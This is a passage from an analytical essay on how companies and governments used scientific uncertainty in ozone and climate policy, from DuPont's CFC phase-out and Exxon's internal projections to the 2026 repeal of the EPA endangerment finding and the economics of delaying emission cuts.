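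A federal task force set a similar condition in 1975, recommending restrictions on CFCs if the Academy's study confirmed the task force's assessment. That year Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed. Many buyers had already switched by the time the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned "non-essential" uses, mainly spray cans, in 1978. Smith puts DuPont's loss at a third of its CFC business.

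DuPont kept asking for more time after the two or three years ran out. In 1980, when the Academy's estimate was at its highest, the EPA proposed extending the rules beyond aerosols and eventually banning CFCs. DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of producers and users, to oppose the proposal. Then the estimates fell, the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, and the public lost interest.

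DuPont's research spending is more revealing than its public statements. According to Smith, it spent an average of about $1 million a year on atmospheric science from 1972 to 1982. It had also been spending $3–4 million a year on substitutes, but in the early 1980s it spent nothing on them. DuPont had a commercial reason for this, since customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs. But a company honestly waiting for an answer should prepare for either one. Atmospheric research could show whether the world had to give up CFCs, but it could not shorten the time needed to replace them, which DuPont later put at about five years.

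### From Vienna to DuPont's reversal

In March 1985, after failing to agree on any limits, negotiators signed the Vienna Convention, which called for research and the exchange of information. A British group led by Joe Farman had detected a 40% loss of ozone over Antarctica the previous October, during the southern spring, but did not publish until May 1985. Scientists had expected gradual thinning, and nobody had predicted a loss so large or so fast. They disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or some natural process had caused the loss.

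In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, reviewed industry production figures and found that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales. Using standard models, they found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted the analysis, and the company changed its public position that September. On this point, DuPont's public position lagged its private analysis by about three months, compared with decades at the tobacco companies.

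In September 1986, DuPont issued a statement explaining why it had thought it safe to wait. It had believed that depletion would be gradual, that scientists would have answers fairly soon, and that world production was not growing. But production was now growing, and DuPont had come to think that some of the key questions could take decades to resolve. It therefore concluded that it would be "prudent to limit world-wide emissions" while research continued. DuPont still described the uncertainties as large, but it now saw them as a reason for limits because they would not be resolved soon. It also cited measurements that showed no lasting change in global ozone over twenty years, and did not mention the Antarctic hole.

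Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Almost immediately afterwards, an American-led expedition that had flown instruments over Antarctica reported finding chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above), strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists that included McFarland, confirmed the link. It also found that ozone had already declined by 1.7–3% over the Northern Hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter.

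Three US senators had written to DuPont on 22 February 1988 asking it to honor its old promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March, repeating the promise but saying that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. On 24 March, after the panel published its findings, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. The same article reported that the company now considered the treaty's 50% cut too weak to prevent serious damage.

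Heckert said later that DuPont had acted as soon as it had hard evidence. Maxwell and Briscoe are skeptical, because the company had already begun moving toward substitutes in 1986 and knew that the panel's findings would bring stricter rules anyway. The dates fit both accounts. The evidence probably determined when DuPont made its announcement, and its existing plans made the announcement much less costly. DuPont gave no date for ending CFC production and was still making CFCs in 1995, by then arguing that governments and customers needed them for existing equipment.

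### A first cut, with a date for another look

The negotiators in Montreal agreed to cut CFC production by 50% by 2000 and to have scientists review the evidence along the way, so that governments could change the target. They could do this without agreeing on how much ozone CFCs would destroy. A country could sign without believing the highest estimate or giving up its right to ask for more evidence. Economists have studied when acting in steps like this is worthwhile, especially for climate change.

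The reviews started soon. A 1989 report in the archive of NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, describes the protocol's procedures for assessment and review. The report drew on a parallel study of the safety of CFC alternatives, sponsored by fifteen CFC manufacturers and involving more than 50 scientists. In London in June 1990, governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. The United States later moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995, after DuPont executives had encouraged the EPA to move faster.

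Without these revisions the treaty would probably have been inadequate. EPA officials had said in 1986 that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. If they were right, a 50% cut spread over more than a decade would have slowed the buildup without ending it. But customers learned from the first cut that supplies were going to shrink, and few of them would design a new product around a chemical they might not be able to buy.

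Having no treaty would have been worse. In its 1986 statement, DuPont acknowledged that every model predicted significant depletion if emissions grew to three to five times their level at the time. Emissions growing at 4% a year would triple in 28 years. The models had also failed to predict the Antarctic hole, so there was little reason to trust that the damage would be no worse than they predicted.

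Better evidence could not settle the dispute over who should pay. Developing countries argued in London that they had not caused the problem, since industrialized countries used more than 80% of all CFCs. They wanted money and access to the new technology. The industrialized countries set up a fund to help them and made a vaguer promise about technology, but refused to require companies to license their CFC substitutes.

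### Precaution or cheaper substitutes?

The diplomats credited the agreement to a new sense of responsibility for the planet. Their explanation is partly right, and so is the less flattering one that replacing CFCs had become cheap enough, but neither explains the timing.

In 1980, the Academy was predicting a 16.5% loss of ozone and the EPA had a proposal ready, but governments did not adopt wider limits. They signed the protocol in 1987, when the Academy's latest estimate was about a fifth as high, so a willingness to act on uncertain evidence does not explain the treaty by itself. In the intervening years, governments had learned of the Antarctic hole, which satellite images made easy for anyone to see. Although nobody had established its cause, the hole was a good reason to worry more, because no model had predicted such a large loss. The protocol was precautionary in that governments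 acted without waiting for an explanation, though they did have evidence of a serious problem.

The cost explanation has a similar difficulty, because DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. It had also published its findings on possible substitutes in 1980, so their discovery cannot explain why it changed sides in 1986. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners could afford the higher price because CFCs were only a small part of the cost of their products. The price even appealed to DuPont, whose CFC business had earned little since the 1978 ban, and a worldwide limit would create a market for specialized chemicals that few rivals could make. Rules for the United States alone could have put American producers at a disadvantage again. After the 1978 ban, they lost an estimated 20% of the world market while European producers kept selling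 CFCs for spray cans.

Much of the saving came after the treaty. DuPont had planned to sell electronics manufacturers a replacement for the CFC they used to clean circuit boards, but they switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. Use of CFCs in sprays and foam also fell quickly, and demand for the two main CFCs dropped faster than DuPont had expected. Companies were waiting for regulation before they developed cheap substitutes, so an official who insisted on having those substitutes before regulating would have delayed both.

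The ozone debate is a warning about C, the cost of acting in the break-even formula. People argued mostly about the size of the danger, but early claims about the cost were no more reliable. In 1975 a DuPont spokesman said CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year and 200,000 jobs to the American economy. That might be a fair measure of what the country would lose if refrigerators and air conditioners disappeared, but it is a poor guide to the cost of filling them with another refrigerant.

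Maxwell and Briscoe concluded that the protocol needed political will, scientific knowledge and commercial interest together. A single case cannot prove that all three were necessary, but the failure to extend the rules in 1980 suggests that an alarming scientific estimate was not enough without political will and commercial interest. They doubted that climate change would offer the same opportunity. Buyers of refrigerators and air conditioners each paid a small share of the cost of replacing CFCs, and the largest producer stood to gain. Maxwell and Briscoe expected the costs of limiting climate change to fall heavily on particular groups and the benefits to be spread widely.

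## Climate: how industry and governments used doubt

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide (CO₂), which lets sunlight reach the ground but slows the escape of heat into space. By the late 1970s most scientists who studied the question expected more CO₂ to warm the planet, but they were much less sure by how much. For decades the usual estimate of the warming from a doubling of CO₂ was between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and the lower figure would justify a much gentler policy than the higher one. Scientists also could not yet distinguish human-caused warming from natural variations in temperature.

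An oil company that called climate science unfinished in 1980 was right. Oil companies had less reason than DuPont to want the argument to end, because DuPont could sell its customers another refrigerant, while oil companies had nothing comparable to sell to drivers. Comparing the industry's public statements with what its own scientists were telling managers helps show how honestly it used doubt.

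### What Exxon's scientists expected

Exxon is the best-documented case, because it ran its own climate research and many of its internal papers are now public. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications for projections of global temperature. They found 16 in twelve documents from 1977 to 2003, of which seven were internal memos and five were published papers.

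They checked the projections against later temperatures in two ways. The simpler one compares the warming per decade. But a modeler can understand the climate perfectly and still miss on this measure, because people burned more or less fuel than the modeler assumed. The second test therefore compares the warming with the change in radiative forcing, which is the extra energy that the added gases trap. For CO₂ alone the forcing, in watts per square meter, is

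ΔF = 5.35 × ln(new concentration / old concentration),

which comes to 3.7 for a doubling. Dividing the temperature change by the forcing and multiplying by 3.7 gives the warming that a doubling would imply, whatever the path of emissions.

A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between forecast and observation included zero. Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test, and 12 passed the second. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast, so Supran and colleagues also counted each graph or table only once. Counted that way, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 passed the second. Their headline figure of 63 to 83% is the range of these four pass rates.

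Vague forecasts pass this test more easily, because a projection with wide error bars is hard to contradict. The study therefore adds a skill score, which compares a projection's typical error with that of a forecast of no change. If the no-change forecast misses by 0.4°C on average and the model by 0.1°C, the model scores 75%. The average score was 67%, close to the 69% that an earlier study found for 18 academic and government models. One Exxon forecast from 1982 scored 82%, although it narrowly failed the first test. The earliest forecast, from 1977, overestimated the warming and did badly.

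The sixteen projections are weaker evidence than they sound. Seven came from one model and four from another, both built with academic co-authors, and four more came from outside sources and were only passed on by Exxon's scientists. Beating a forecast of "no change" is also easy when the planet is warming. The ±21% uncertainty that Supran and colleagues report for the company's projections is the uncertainty of their average. Individual projections differed from one another by more than that, so a manager who read one memo in 1982 had a forecast less certain than ±21%.

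None of Exxon's scientists suggested that human-caused warming would not occur. On average, they expected warming of 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C in the academic and government models. In ten internal reports and one paper between 1979 and 1985, they estimated when the warming would stand out from natural variation. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, announced in 1995 that scientists had detected a human effect on the climate.

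Exxon published much of this work, and if it knew as much as government scientists did, governments had the same knowledge. The common summary "Exxon knew" can therefore mislead by suggesting that the company was hiding a discovery. The projections are mainly useful as evidence of whether its executives were sincere when they later described the danger as speculative, because they show how seriously the company's own experts took it.

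### What the company told the public

A 1988 Exxon memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. This was partly fair at the time, because the company's own scientists estimated that the warming would not become detectable for several more years. The later statements are harder to defend. The right-hand column below contains only statements from ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999.

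| Question | Exxon's scientists | ExxonMobil in public |
|---|---|---|
| Can models project warming? | Yes, by about 0.20°C per decade on average | "Completely unproven climate models" or "sheer speculation" (1999) |
| When can people detect the human effect? | About 2000, give or take five years | Uncertainties still limit any objective measure of the human role (2004) |
| How would 600 parts per million of CO₂ differ from 450? | By 1.3°C (1982) | "We do not really know" (2015) |

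The last row shows Rex Tillerson, then the company's chief executive, stretching a real uncertainty. He spoke as if scientists could give no range for the warming caused by going from 450 to 600 parts per million. By the formula above, that increase has about 42% of the effect of a doubling. If a doubling brings between 1.5 and 4.5°C, the extra warming is between 0.6 and 1.9°C, a wide range that could matter a great deal for policy.

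In an earlier study, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) covered more of the company's communications. They read 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in the *New York Times* written in the style of opinion columns. They recorded each document's position on whether climate change is real, human-caused, serious and solvable. After they allowed for reasonable doubt, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents accepted that it is real and human-caused. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt. Twenty-four documents, none of them advertorials, discussed "stranded assets", oil and gas reserves that the company might never be able to sell if governments limited emissions.

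ExxonMobil called the first press reports about its files false and "deliberately cherry-picked", and told people to read the documents and make up their own minds. Supran and Oreskes presented their study as a response to that invitation in an op-ed reprinted in Harvard University's *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change*. ExxonMobil also attacked the study, according to *ExxonMobil Attacks New Study That Exposes Its Climate Deception…Again* (Mulvey, 2017), a post for an advocacy group that campaigns against the company. The argument continued in the journal, where Supran and Oreskes answered a published critique in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020).

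Exxon and Mobil were competitors before 1999, and the earlier advertorials were Mobil's, so a contrast between Exxon's memos and Mobil's advertisements does not show one company contradicting itself. Supran and colleagues are more careful in 2023, when they attribute the doubt to "Mobil and ExxonMobil Corp". This objection does not apply to the merged company's own statements, because by then it employed Exxon's scientists and owned Exxon's files.

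The researchers are not neutral about the company. They disclose that two of them have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for selling fossil fuel shares, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the 2023 study, according to the University of Miami's record of the paper. As with Fisher's tobacco money, these ties matter more for judgment calls, such as whether an advertorial expresses doubt, than for the temperature projections, which anyone can compare with measured temperatures.

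### Three strategy documents

From 1989 the Global Climate Coalition represented oil, coal, car and other firms that opposed mandatory cuts in emissions. In 1995 its scientific advisers drafted an internal primer on climate science. The draft became public through a lawsuit, and Andrew Revkin described it in the *New York Times* in 2009. The advisers wrote that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect is "well established" and "cannot be denied". They also reviewed prominent skeptics' theories, such as the claim that changes in the sun explained the warming, and judged that these "do not offer convincing arguments" against the standard account.

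The coalition's operating committee ordered the removal of the section rebutting the skeptics. That is more telling than the admission about the greenhouse effect, which many honest skeptics of climate policy would also have made. The same draft said that nobody could yet accurately predict the size, timing or effects of the warming, and coalition members could have honestly repeated that. By cutting the rebuttal, the committee kept weaker arguments in circulation after its own advisers had rejected them.

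In 1998 a group that met at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association in the United States, drew up a plan to influence public opinion about the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty negotiated the year before under which industrial countries would cut their emissions. The plan defined victory as the moment when average citizens "understand (recognize) uncertainties in climate science". The group proposed recruiting and training scientists without a long history in the climate debate, so that journalists would hear new and apparently independent voices.

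The plan resembles what tobacco companies had done earlier. Brown & Williamson, for example, called doubt its "product" in a 1969 memo. But the petroleum institute's document was a proposal, and it does not show how much of the plan anyone carried out. Wanting citizens to understand uncertainty is not wrong, but the plan's measure of success was. The planners would have counted it a victory if the public became more doubtful even while the evidence became stronger, and they set no goal of teaching people what scientists had already established.

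In a 2002 memo, the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republican politicians to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue", because voters would demand action if they came to believe that scientists agreed. He added that the debate was "closing [against us] but not yet closed". An honest appeal to uncertainty should weaken as the evidence comes in, but Luntz treated the remaining doubt as an opportunity that would soon run out. In 2019 he told a Senate committee that he had been wrong about climate change.

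None of these documents shows what a particular politician believed. A politician can repeat a consultant's talking point and be quite sure it is true.

### President Bush's letter

On 13 March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to four Republican senators that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol because it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. He also withdrew a campaign promise to limit CO₂ from power plants, citing the likely effect on electricity prices, his view that CO₂ was not a "pollutant" under the Clean Air Act, and the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge" about the causes of climate change and its solutions.

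The appeal to uncertainty was therefore one of several arguments, and probably not the main one. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that would exempt developing countries or seriously damage the economy, and many of those senators accepted the science. Bush cannot have taken the phrase from Luntz's memo, which came a year after his letter.

The Bush White House put its questions about climate science to the National Academy of Sciences, a body it did not control, which was a step the tobacco companies had avoided. In June 2001 the Academy replied that greenhouse gases were accumulating because of human activities and raising temperatures, though it could not rule out that natural variability explained a significant part of the change. Bush acknowledged the findings, stressed what remained unknown, and continued to reject the treaty.

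He had reasons for this that better climate science could not have changed. A treaty that left out the fastest-growing emitters might achieve little, and some economists favored starting with small cuts and making larger ones later. But if those were his reasons, the state of the science was not the obstacle to the treaty. Citing it implied that a few more years of research might change the decision, and the Academy's answer suggests that they would not have.

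### The same few scientists

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that the tobacco and climate debates resemble each other because some of the same people took part in both. They focus on four physicists who became prominent in American science during the Cold War. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, helped the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds distribute money for medical research. S. Fred Singer disputed the evidence on second-hand smoke and on the ozone layer. William Nierenberg chaired an acid rain panel for the Reagan administration, and Singer was a member. Seitz, Nierenberg and the astrophysicist Robert Jastrow founded the George C. Marshall Institute. The institute first defended Reagan's missile defense plan, and in 1989 it published a report that emphasized the sun's role in global warming.

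None of the four was a leading researcher on all of these subjects. Oreskes and Conway think politics united them more than money did. The physicists had spent their careers opposing communism and came to see environmental regulation as a step toward government control of the economy. They asked for more proof, promoted other possible causes, and insisted that newspapers give both sides equal space.

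People who dread the remedy for a problem have a motive to doubt the problem itself. This motive explains why accomplished scientists who did not need the money kept defending weak positions. It also means that a reader cannot detect motivated doubt just by looking for payments.

The most detailed criticism of Oreskes and Conway's account concerns a 1983 report on CO₂ that Nierenberg's committee wrote for the National Academy. Oreskes and Conway say the report played down the danger early on because Nierenberg let the economists' calmer chapters set its tone. His son Nicolas Nierenberg, with Walter and Victoria Tschinkel, replied in a history journal in 2010 that the committee had agreed on its conclusions and that its call for "caution, not panic" was close to the common view of the time. Nicolas had an obvious family interest, but the three worked from the committee's records and make a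 good point about dates. Nobody had detected human-caused warming in 1983, so it is a mistake to read the skepticism of 1995 into the report's caution.

It is also unclear how much four men can explain. They did not all work on every issue, and Jastrow, for example, had no important part in the defense of tobacco. Governments limited CFCs in 1987 and Congress passed a program to cut acid rain in 1990 despite the same arguments from some of the same people, so these methods do not reliably prevent action. They seem to work best where action is expensive and opposition is already strong, as with climate change, but that makes it difficult to say how much of the delay the doubt caused. The Senate's 95 votes suggest that many politicians would have resisted the Kyoto Protocol even if no one had questioned the science.

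A last objection is that Oreskes and Conway's book makes it too easy to dismiss critics by association. Readers who know the pattern may see it in anyone who asks for more evidence. Oreskes and Conway can show that their subjects kept repeating claims after other scientists had answered them, which is a fair complaint about conduct. But a new critic with a new argument deserves an answer to it before anyone questions the critic's conduct.

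### The endangerment finding, from 2007 to 2026

The Bush administration declined to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, arguing that it lacked the authority and that the science was too unsettled. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled that the EPA did have the authority, and that it could cite scientific uncertainty as a reason not to regulate only if it stated that the uncertainty was "so profound that it precludes EPA from making a reasoned judgment" about whether the gases contribute to global warming.

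The EPA's 2009 "endangerment finding" held that six greenhouse gases threaten the health and welfare of current and future generations, and it became the legal basis for vehicle emission standards under three presidents, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*.

In 2025 the Trump administration set out to reverse the EPA's endangerment finding, at first partly on scientific grounds. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers well known for criticizing mainstream climate projections. This Climate Working Group reported in July 2025 that CO₂-induced warming appeared to do less economic damage than commonly believed and that many climate models exaggerated warming. It also said that American policies would have an undetectably small direct effect on the global climate. The EPA's proposal to rescind the finding, published in August, drew on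 the group's work as well as legal arguments.

A National Academies committee responded in September that the 2009 finding was accurate, that stronger evidence now supported it, and that research had since resolved much of what was uncertain in 2009. In January 2026 a federal court ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires balanced membership and open proceedings. The court did not decide whether the group's science was right. The law's requirements let outsiders judge how a government chose its experts, and similar safeguards were missing when tobacco companies chose which studies doctors would see.

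On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed the finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. By then it was relying on different arguments. According to Mondaq, its main argument was that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. It also argued that the standards were futile. *Trump EPA Has Mounted Some Truly Elegant Arguments*, Wojick's defense of the repeal, quotes the agency's claim that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would have "no material impact on global climate indicators through 2100".

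The argument that one source's cuts are futile is about the remedy, so it can be true even if the danger is certain. But whether a cut is worthwhile depends on how its effect compares with its cost, not on how small the effect is. Suppose that warming will cost the world 1,000, and that a hundred sources each cause 1% of it and could each stop at a cost of 5. Each source's share is hardly noticeable, but together they would save 1,000 by spending 500. A better version of the argument is that one country would pay while the whole world benefited and others might do nothing. Bush also made this complaint about the Kyoto Protocol.

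The agency said it had reached its figure with "the same types of models" that earlier administrations used. The working group had just criticized those models as unreliable. A lawyer can consistently argue that a measure fails even on the other side's assumptions. But someone who really thought the models were too uncertain to show danger should doubt them equally when they show that a policy would have no effect.

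### Why the science could go while the policy stayed

The EPA still wanted to repeal the finding after it stopped relying on the working group's conclusions, so scientific doubt was not necessary to the decision. Because the decision rested on the wording of a statute, no climate study could have changed it.

This doesn't show that officials were lying about their doubts, and some may well have gone on believing that the danger was exaggerated. Agencies commonly offer several grounds and keep those that look safest in court. To rely on scientific uncertainty under the 2007 decision, the EPA would have had to show that the uncertainty was profound, soon after the National Academies had reported the opposite. A win on legal authority would also last longer, because a later administration can review the science again but cannot give itself a power that the courts say it lacks. The press release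 that Wojick quotes still includes the complaint that vehicles add "an unknown amount" to greenhouse gas concentrations, so the publicity still used the language of uncertainty even though the legal case no longer depended on it.

The legal argument for the rescission may be no stronger. In the Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026), a lawyer who sympathizes with the agency's reading of the act and once drafted a brief in its favor nevertheless calls the agency's arguments "wholly unpersuasive", because the Supreme Court ruled the other way in 2007 and rarely reconsiders how it has interpreted a statute. He argues that if the Court misread the law, Congress has to correct it.

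Seventeen health and environmental groups sued over the repeal on 18 February 2026, and a coalition of states and local governments followed in March. The docket in Martire (2026) shows that twenty-five other states and the American Petroleum Institute asked to join the case, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. On 5 October the federal appeals court in Washington refused a request from a group of young people to suspend the repeal while the case continues, finding that they had not met the "stringent" requirements for such an order (Climate Litigation Database, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*). It also refused to put the case on hold while the EPA considers petitions to reconsider, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their briefs. The repeal therefore remains in force, and the judges could rule on it without deciding how dangerous greenhouse gases are.

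## Climate economics: the case for waiting to learn more

An economist could accept everything Exxon's scientists expected about warming and still advise governments to start with small cuts in emissions and make larger ones later. This advice rests on the most respectable version of the appeal to uncertainty. If people will soon learn whether they need a costly step, and the delay does no damage, waiting is better even when the danger is probably real, because it saves the whole cost if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

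### What an open choice is worth

In 1974, economists studying land-use decisions worked out the option value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the irreversible development of wilderness. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a highway around Paris that would cut through public forests.

Suppose such a road would bring benefits worth 10, and the forest is equally likely to prove worth nothing or 18. The forest is worth 9 on average, so building now brings an expected gain of 1. But suppose the planners can also wait a few years and learn the forest's true value, although a later road would be worth only 8. They would then build only if the forest proved worthless. This gives them an even chance of gaining 8, or 4 on average, so waiting is better than building now.

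Planners who didn't account for what they would learn would value leaving the forest alone at 0 instead of 4. Arrow and Fisher called this difference quasi-option value. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

According to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, this value depends on uncertainty, an irreversible decision and an opportunity to learn more. If the planners in the example had no opportunity to learn, they should build now, because waiting a few years would leave them with a less useful road and no new knowledge.

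In both 1974 papers, waiting protected the land. With climate change, it is less obvious which choice counts as waiting. A government that postpones emissions cuts keeps its money but lets carbon build up in the air, while one that makes the cuts leaves coal in the ground, where people can still burn it later, but spends money it can't get back. Option value is a reason to prefer whichever choice is easier to undo, and people can disagree about which that is.

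### The 1996 argument for later cuts

The IPCC had drawn up illustrative paths for stabilizing the concentration of CO₂ at between 350 and 750 parts per million, but it had not tried to determine whether the world economy could realistically follow them. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*, devised new paths that took the economy into account. Emissions on these paths typically stay close to business as usual in the early decades and then fall steeply below it, as Tol (1998) describes in *The Optimal Timing of Greenhouse Gas Emission Abatement*.

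Tol lists four reasons why delaying emission cuts could be cheaper. Power plants last for decades, and closing them early wastes their remaining useful life. Alternatives to fossil fuels will probably become cheaper. Money set aside now can earn a return, so at 5% a year, about 38 today will cover a cost of 100 in twenty years. Finally, oceans and forests gradually absorb CO₂, so the earlier people emit it, the more will have been absorbed by the time the limit matters.

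The case for waiting doesn't depend on doubting the danger, and it doesn't justify doing nothing, because someone has to develop the cheaper alternatives. Grübler and Messner (1998) recount that Wigley and colleagues objected to short-term cuts so steep that they might be hard to achieve or force equipment to be retired early.

The argument also has little bearing on waiting to learn, because it assumes that governments already know the limit they have to meet. They are like a driver who knows the distance to the airport and is deciding when to leave. A person who appeals to uncertainty claims that nobody knows the limit, and it is not clear that a driver who doesn't know the distance should leave later.

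### When nobody knows the limit

Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, found that uncertainty about the limit was a reason to cut emissions sooner. Their model finds the cheapest way to keep CO₂ below a ceiling. Its main innovation is the cost of changing course quickly. Apart from discounting and technical progress, the cost in each year is proportional to

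x² + D²A²,

where x is the share of emissions that people have cut, A is the amount by which that share rises in a year, and D is the number of years the energy system typically takes to change. Because A is squared, making the same cut in half the time doubles the total cost of adjustment: each year costs four times as much, and there are half as many years.

Earlier models implied that D was about 20 years, roughly the life of cars, appliances and power stations. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought 50 years was also plausible. Roads and cities last longer than cars, and new energy sources had taken about 50 years to grow from 1% to half of their eventual potential. They ran the model with both values and with discount rates of 3% and 5%, and found:

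| What governments know in 1997 | Best cut by 2020, compared with business as usual | Extra cost of starting in 2020 instead of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| The ceiling is 450 parts per million | 19–24% | 25–72% |
| The ceiling is 550 | 3–7% | 2–10% |
| It is 450, 550 or 650, with equal chances, and they will learn which in 2020 | 9–14% | Not estimated |

The average ceiling in the last row is 550, but the best early cut is at least twice as large as when governments know that the ceiling is 550. This is because cutting too little early is a more expensive mistake than cutting too much. If governments make large early cuts and the ceiling turns out to be 650, they have spent some money too early. If they make small ones and it turns out to be 450, they must overhaul the whole energy system quickly, since the concentration passes 450 around 2030 in the model's business-as-usual scenario.

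With high inertia and the lower discount rate, the best early cut is 14% if governments learn the true ceiling in 2020, and 21% if they don't learn it until 2035. So in this model, slower science is a reason for larger early cuts, and arguing that scientists will need decades to answer the question weakens the case for waiting.

The model treats each ceiling as a limit that governments must respect at any price, rather than comparing the cost of cuts with the damage they prevent. This makes a late discovery of a low ceiling very expensive. The model also assumes that the ceilings are equally likely. However, uncertainty favors larger early cuts even when inertia is low, raising the best early cut from 3% to 9% at the higher discount rate. The IPCC similarly concluded that uncertainty about the target tends to favor a sharper break from current trends.

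Tol argued that the cheapest path leaves later generations to pay a larger share of their income than the generation that chose it, and that they may not agree to this. By the time they have to pay, cutting emissions will cost more but the harm from climate change will have changed little, so a later government will have a reason to relax the target. The first government could leave money as compensation, but its successors could take the money and relax the target anyway.

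Tol still thought that Wigley and colleagues were broadly right. In his calculations, the best emissions cuts started small and grew over time, but were never zero. Cuts also follow this pattern if every generation pays the same share of its income, though the early cuts are larger. People who recommend acting later are promising that others will act, and DuPont's record on CFCs shows how hard it can be to get such a promise kept.

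### Two things that are hard to undo

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad 1996) models two opposing option values for a society that expects to learn more about climate damage. Because carbon stays in the air, the society may want to emit less now in case the damage proves serious. It may also want to invest less in pollution control now, since it can't recover that money if the damage proves small.

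Many economists had assumed that the first effect would dominate. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet the standard conditions for being sure of this. According to Times Higher Education, Alistair Ulph also claimed that cutting emissions would be economically damaging and that increasing them might even be beneficial.

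That is a much stronger claim than the one in the journal article. The theory compares two societies that face the same danger, only one of which expects to learn more about it. Suppose the society that expects no new evidence should cut its emissions by 20%, and the prospect of learning lowers the best cut to 15%. The society that expects to learn should then do less than the other, but it should still cut its emissions by 15%.

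Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, explain that the permanence of carbon in the air limits people's later choices only if they would want to remove it faster than nature does. If they only want to emit less, they still can. Gollier and colleagues thought it rather unlikely that people would ever want negative emissions. That judgment looks less safe now, because many later scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C involve removing more CO₂ than people emit.

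The argument about sunk money also has a weakness, because coal plants are expensive and last for decades too. C2ES's *Capital cycles and the timing of climate change policy* (2002) points out that such equipment makes both hasty and late cuts costly. Closing a working coal plant wastes money if the danger turns out to be small, and building a new one wastes money if the danger turns out to be large and the plant has to close early. When an old plant wears out, money will be sunk into a replacement anyway, so choosing a cleaner one puts only the extra cost at stake. For this reason Ha-Duong and colleagues recommended early attention to new and replacement equipment, which is compatible with Wigley and colleagues' objection to scrapping plants early.

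### Does the prospect of learning favor earlier action?

Gollier and colleagues asked, in general terms, whether people should consume less of a substance that may be toxic at the start if they expect better science later. In their model, people consume the substance over two periods, and the damage depends on how much accumulates. Between the periods, scientists learn something about how toxic it is.

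Better science has two effects. People will be able to adjust their later consumption to the true danger, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to make sacrifices now. But their future also becomes more variable, because they will respond strongly to very good or very bad news, and careful people save more when the future is more variable. The first effect depends on risk aversion and the second on what economists call prudence. If v is the value that people get from consumption, these are

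A = −v″/v′ (risk aversion) and P = −v‴/v″ (prudence).

In the cases that Gollier and colleagues could solve, better science favors earlier action only if P is greater than 2A.

For a common family of value functions, whether P is greater than 2A depends on a single number, γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income if γ is 1, and four times as much if γ is 2. P is greater than 2A only when γ is below 1. In a numerical example with γ at 0.5, research that would move people's beliefs from 50–50 to 70–30 reduces the best initial consumption from 10 to 4. With γ at 2, the same research increases it, unless irreversibility prevents this. With γ at exactly 1, a popular choice in climate models, the two effects cancel out, which may be why learning hardly mattered in some of those models.

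The result is awkward for both sides because published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and no amount of climate research will narrow them. It is also counterintuitive. Within this family, the more strongly people dislike risk, the weaker the case for acting early in response to expected learning. But the result applies only to the effect of learning. People who dislike risk may still have good reason to pay for protection, whether or not they expect to learn anything.

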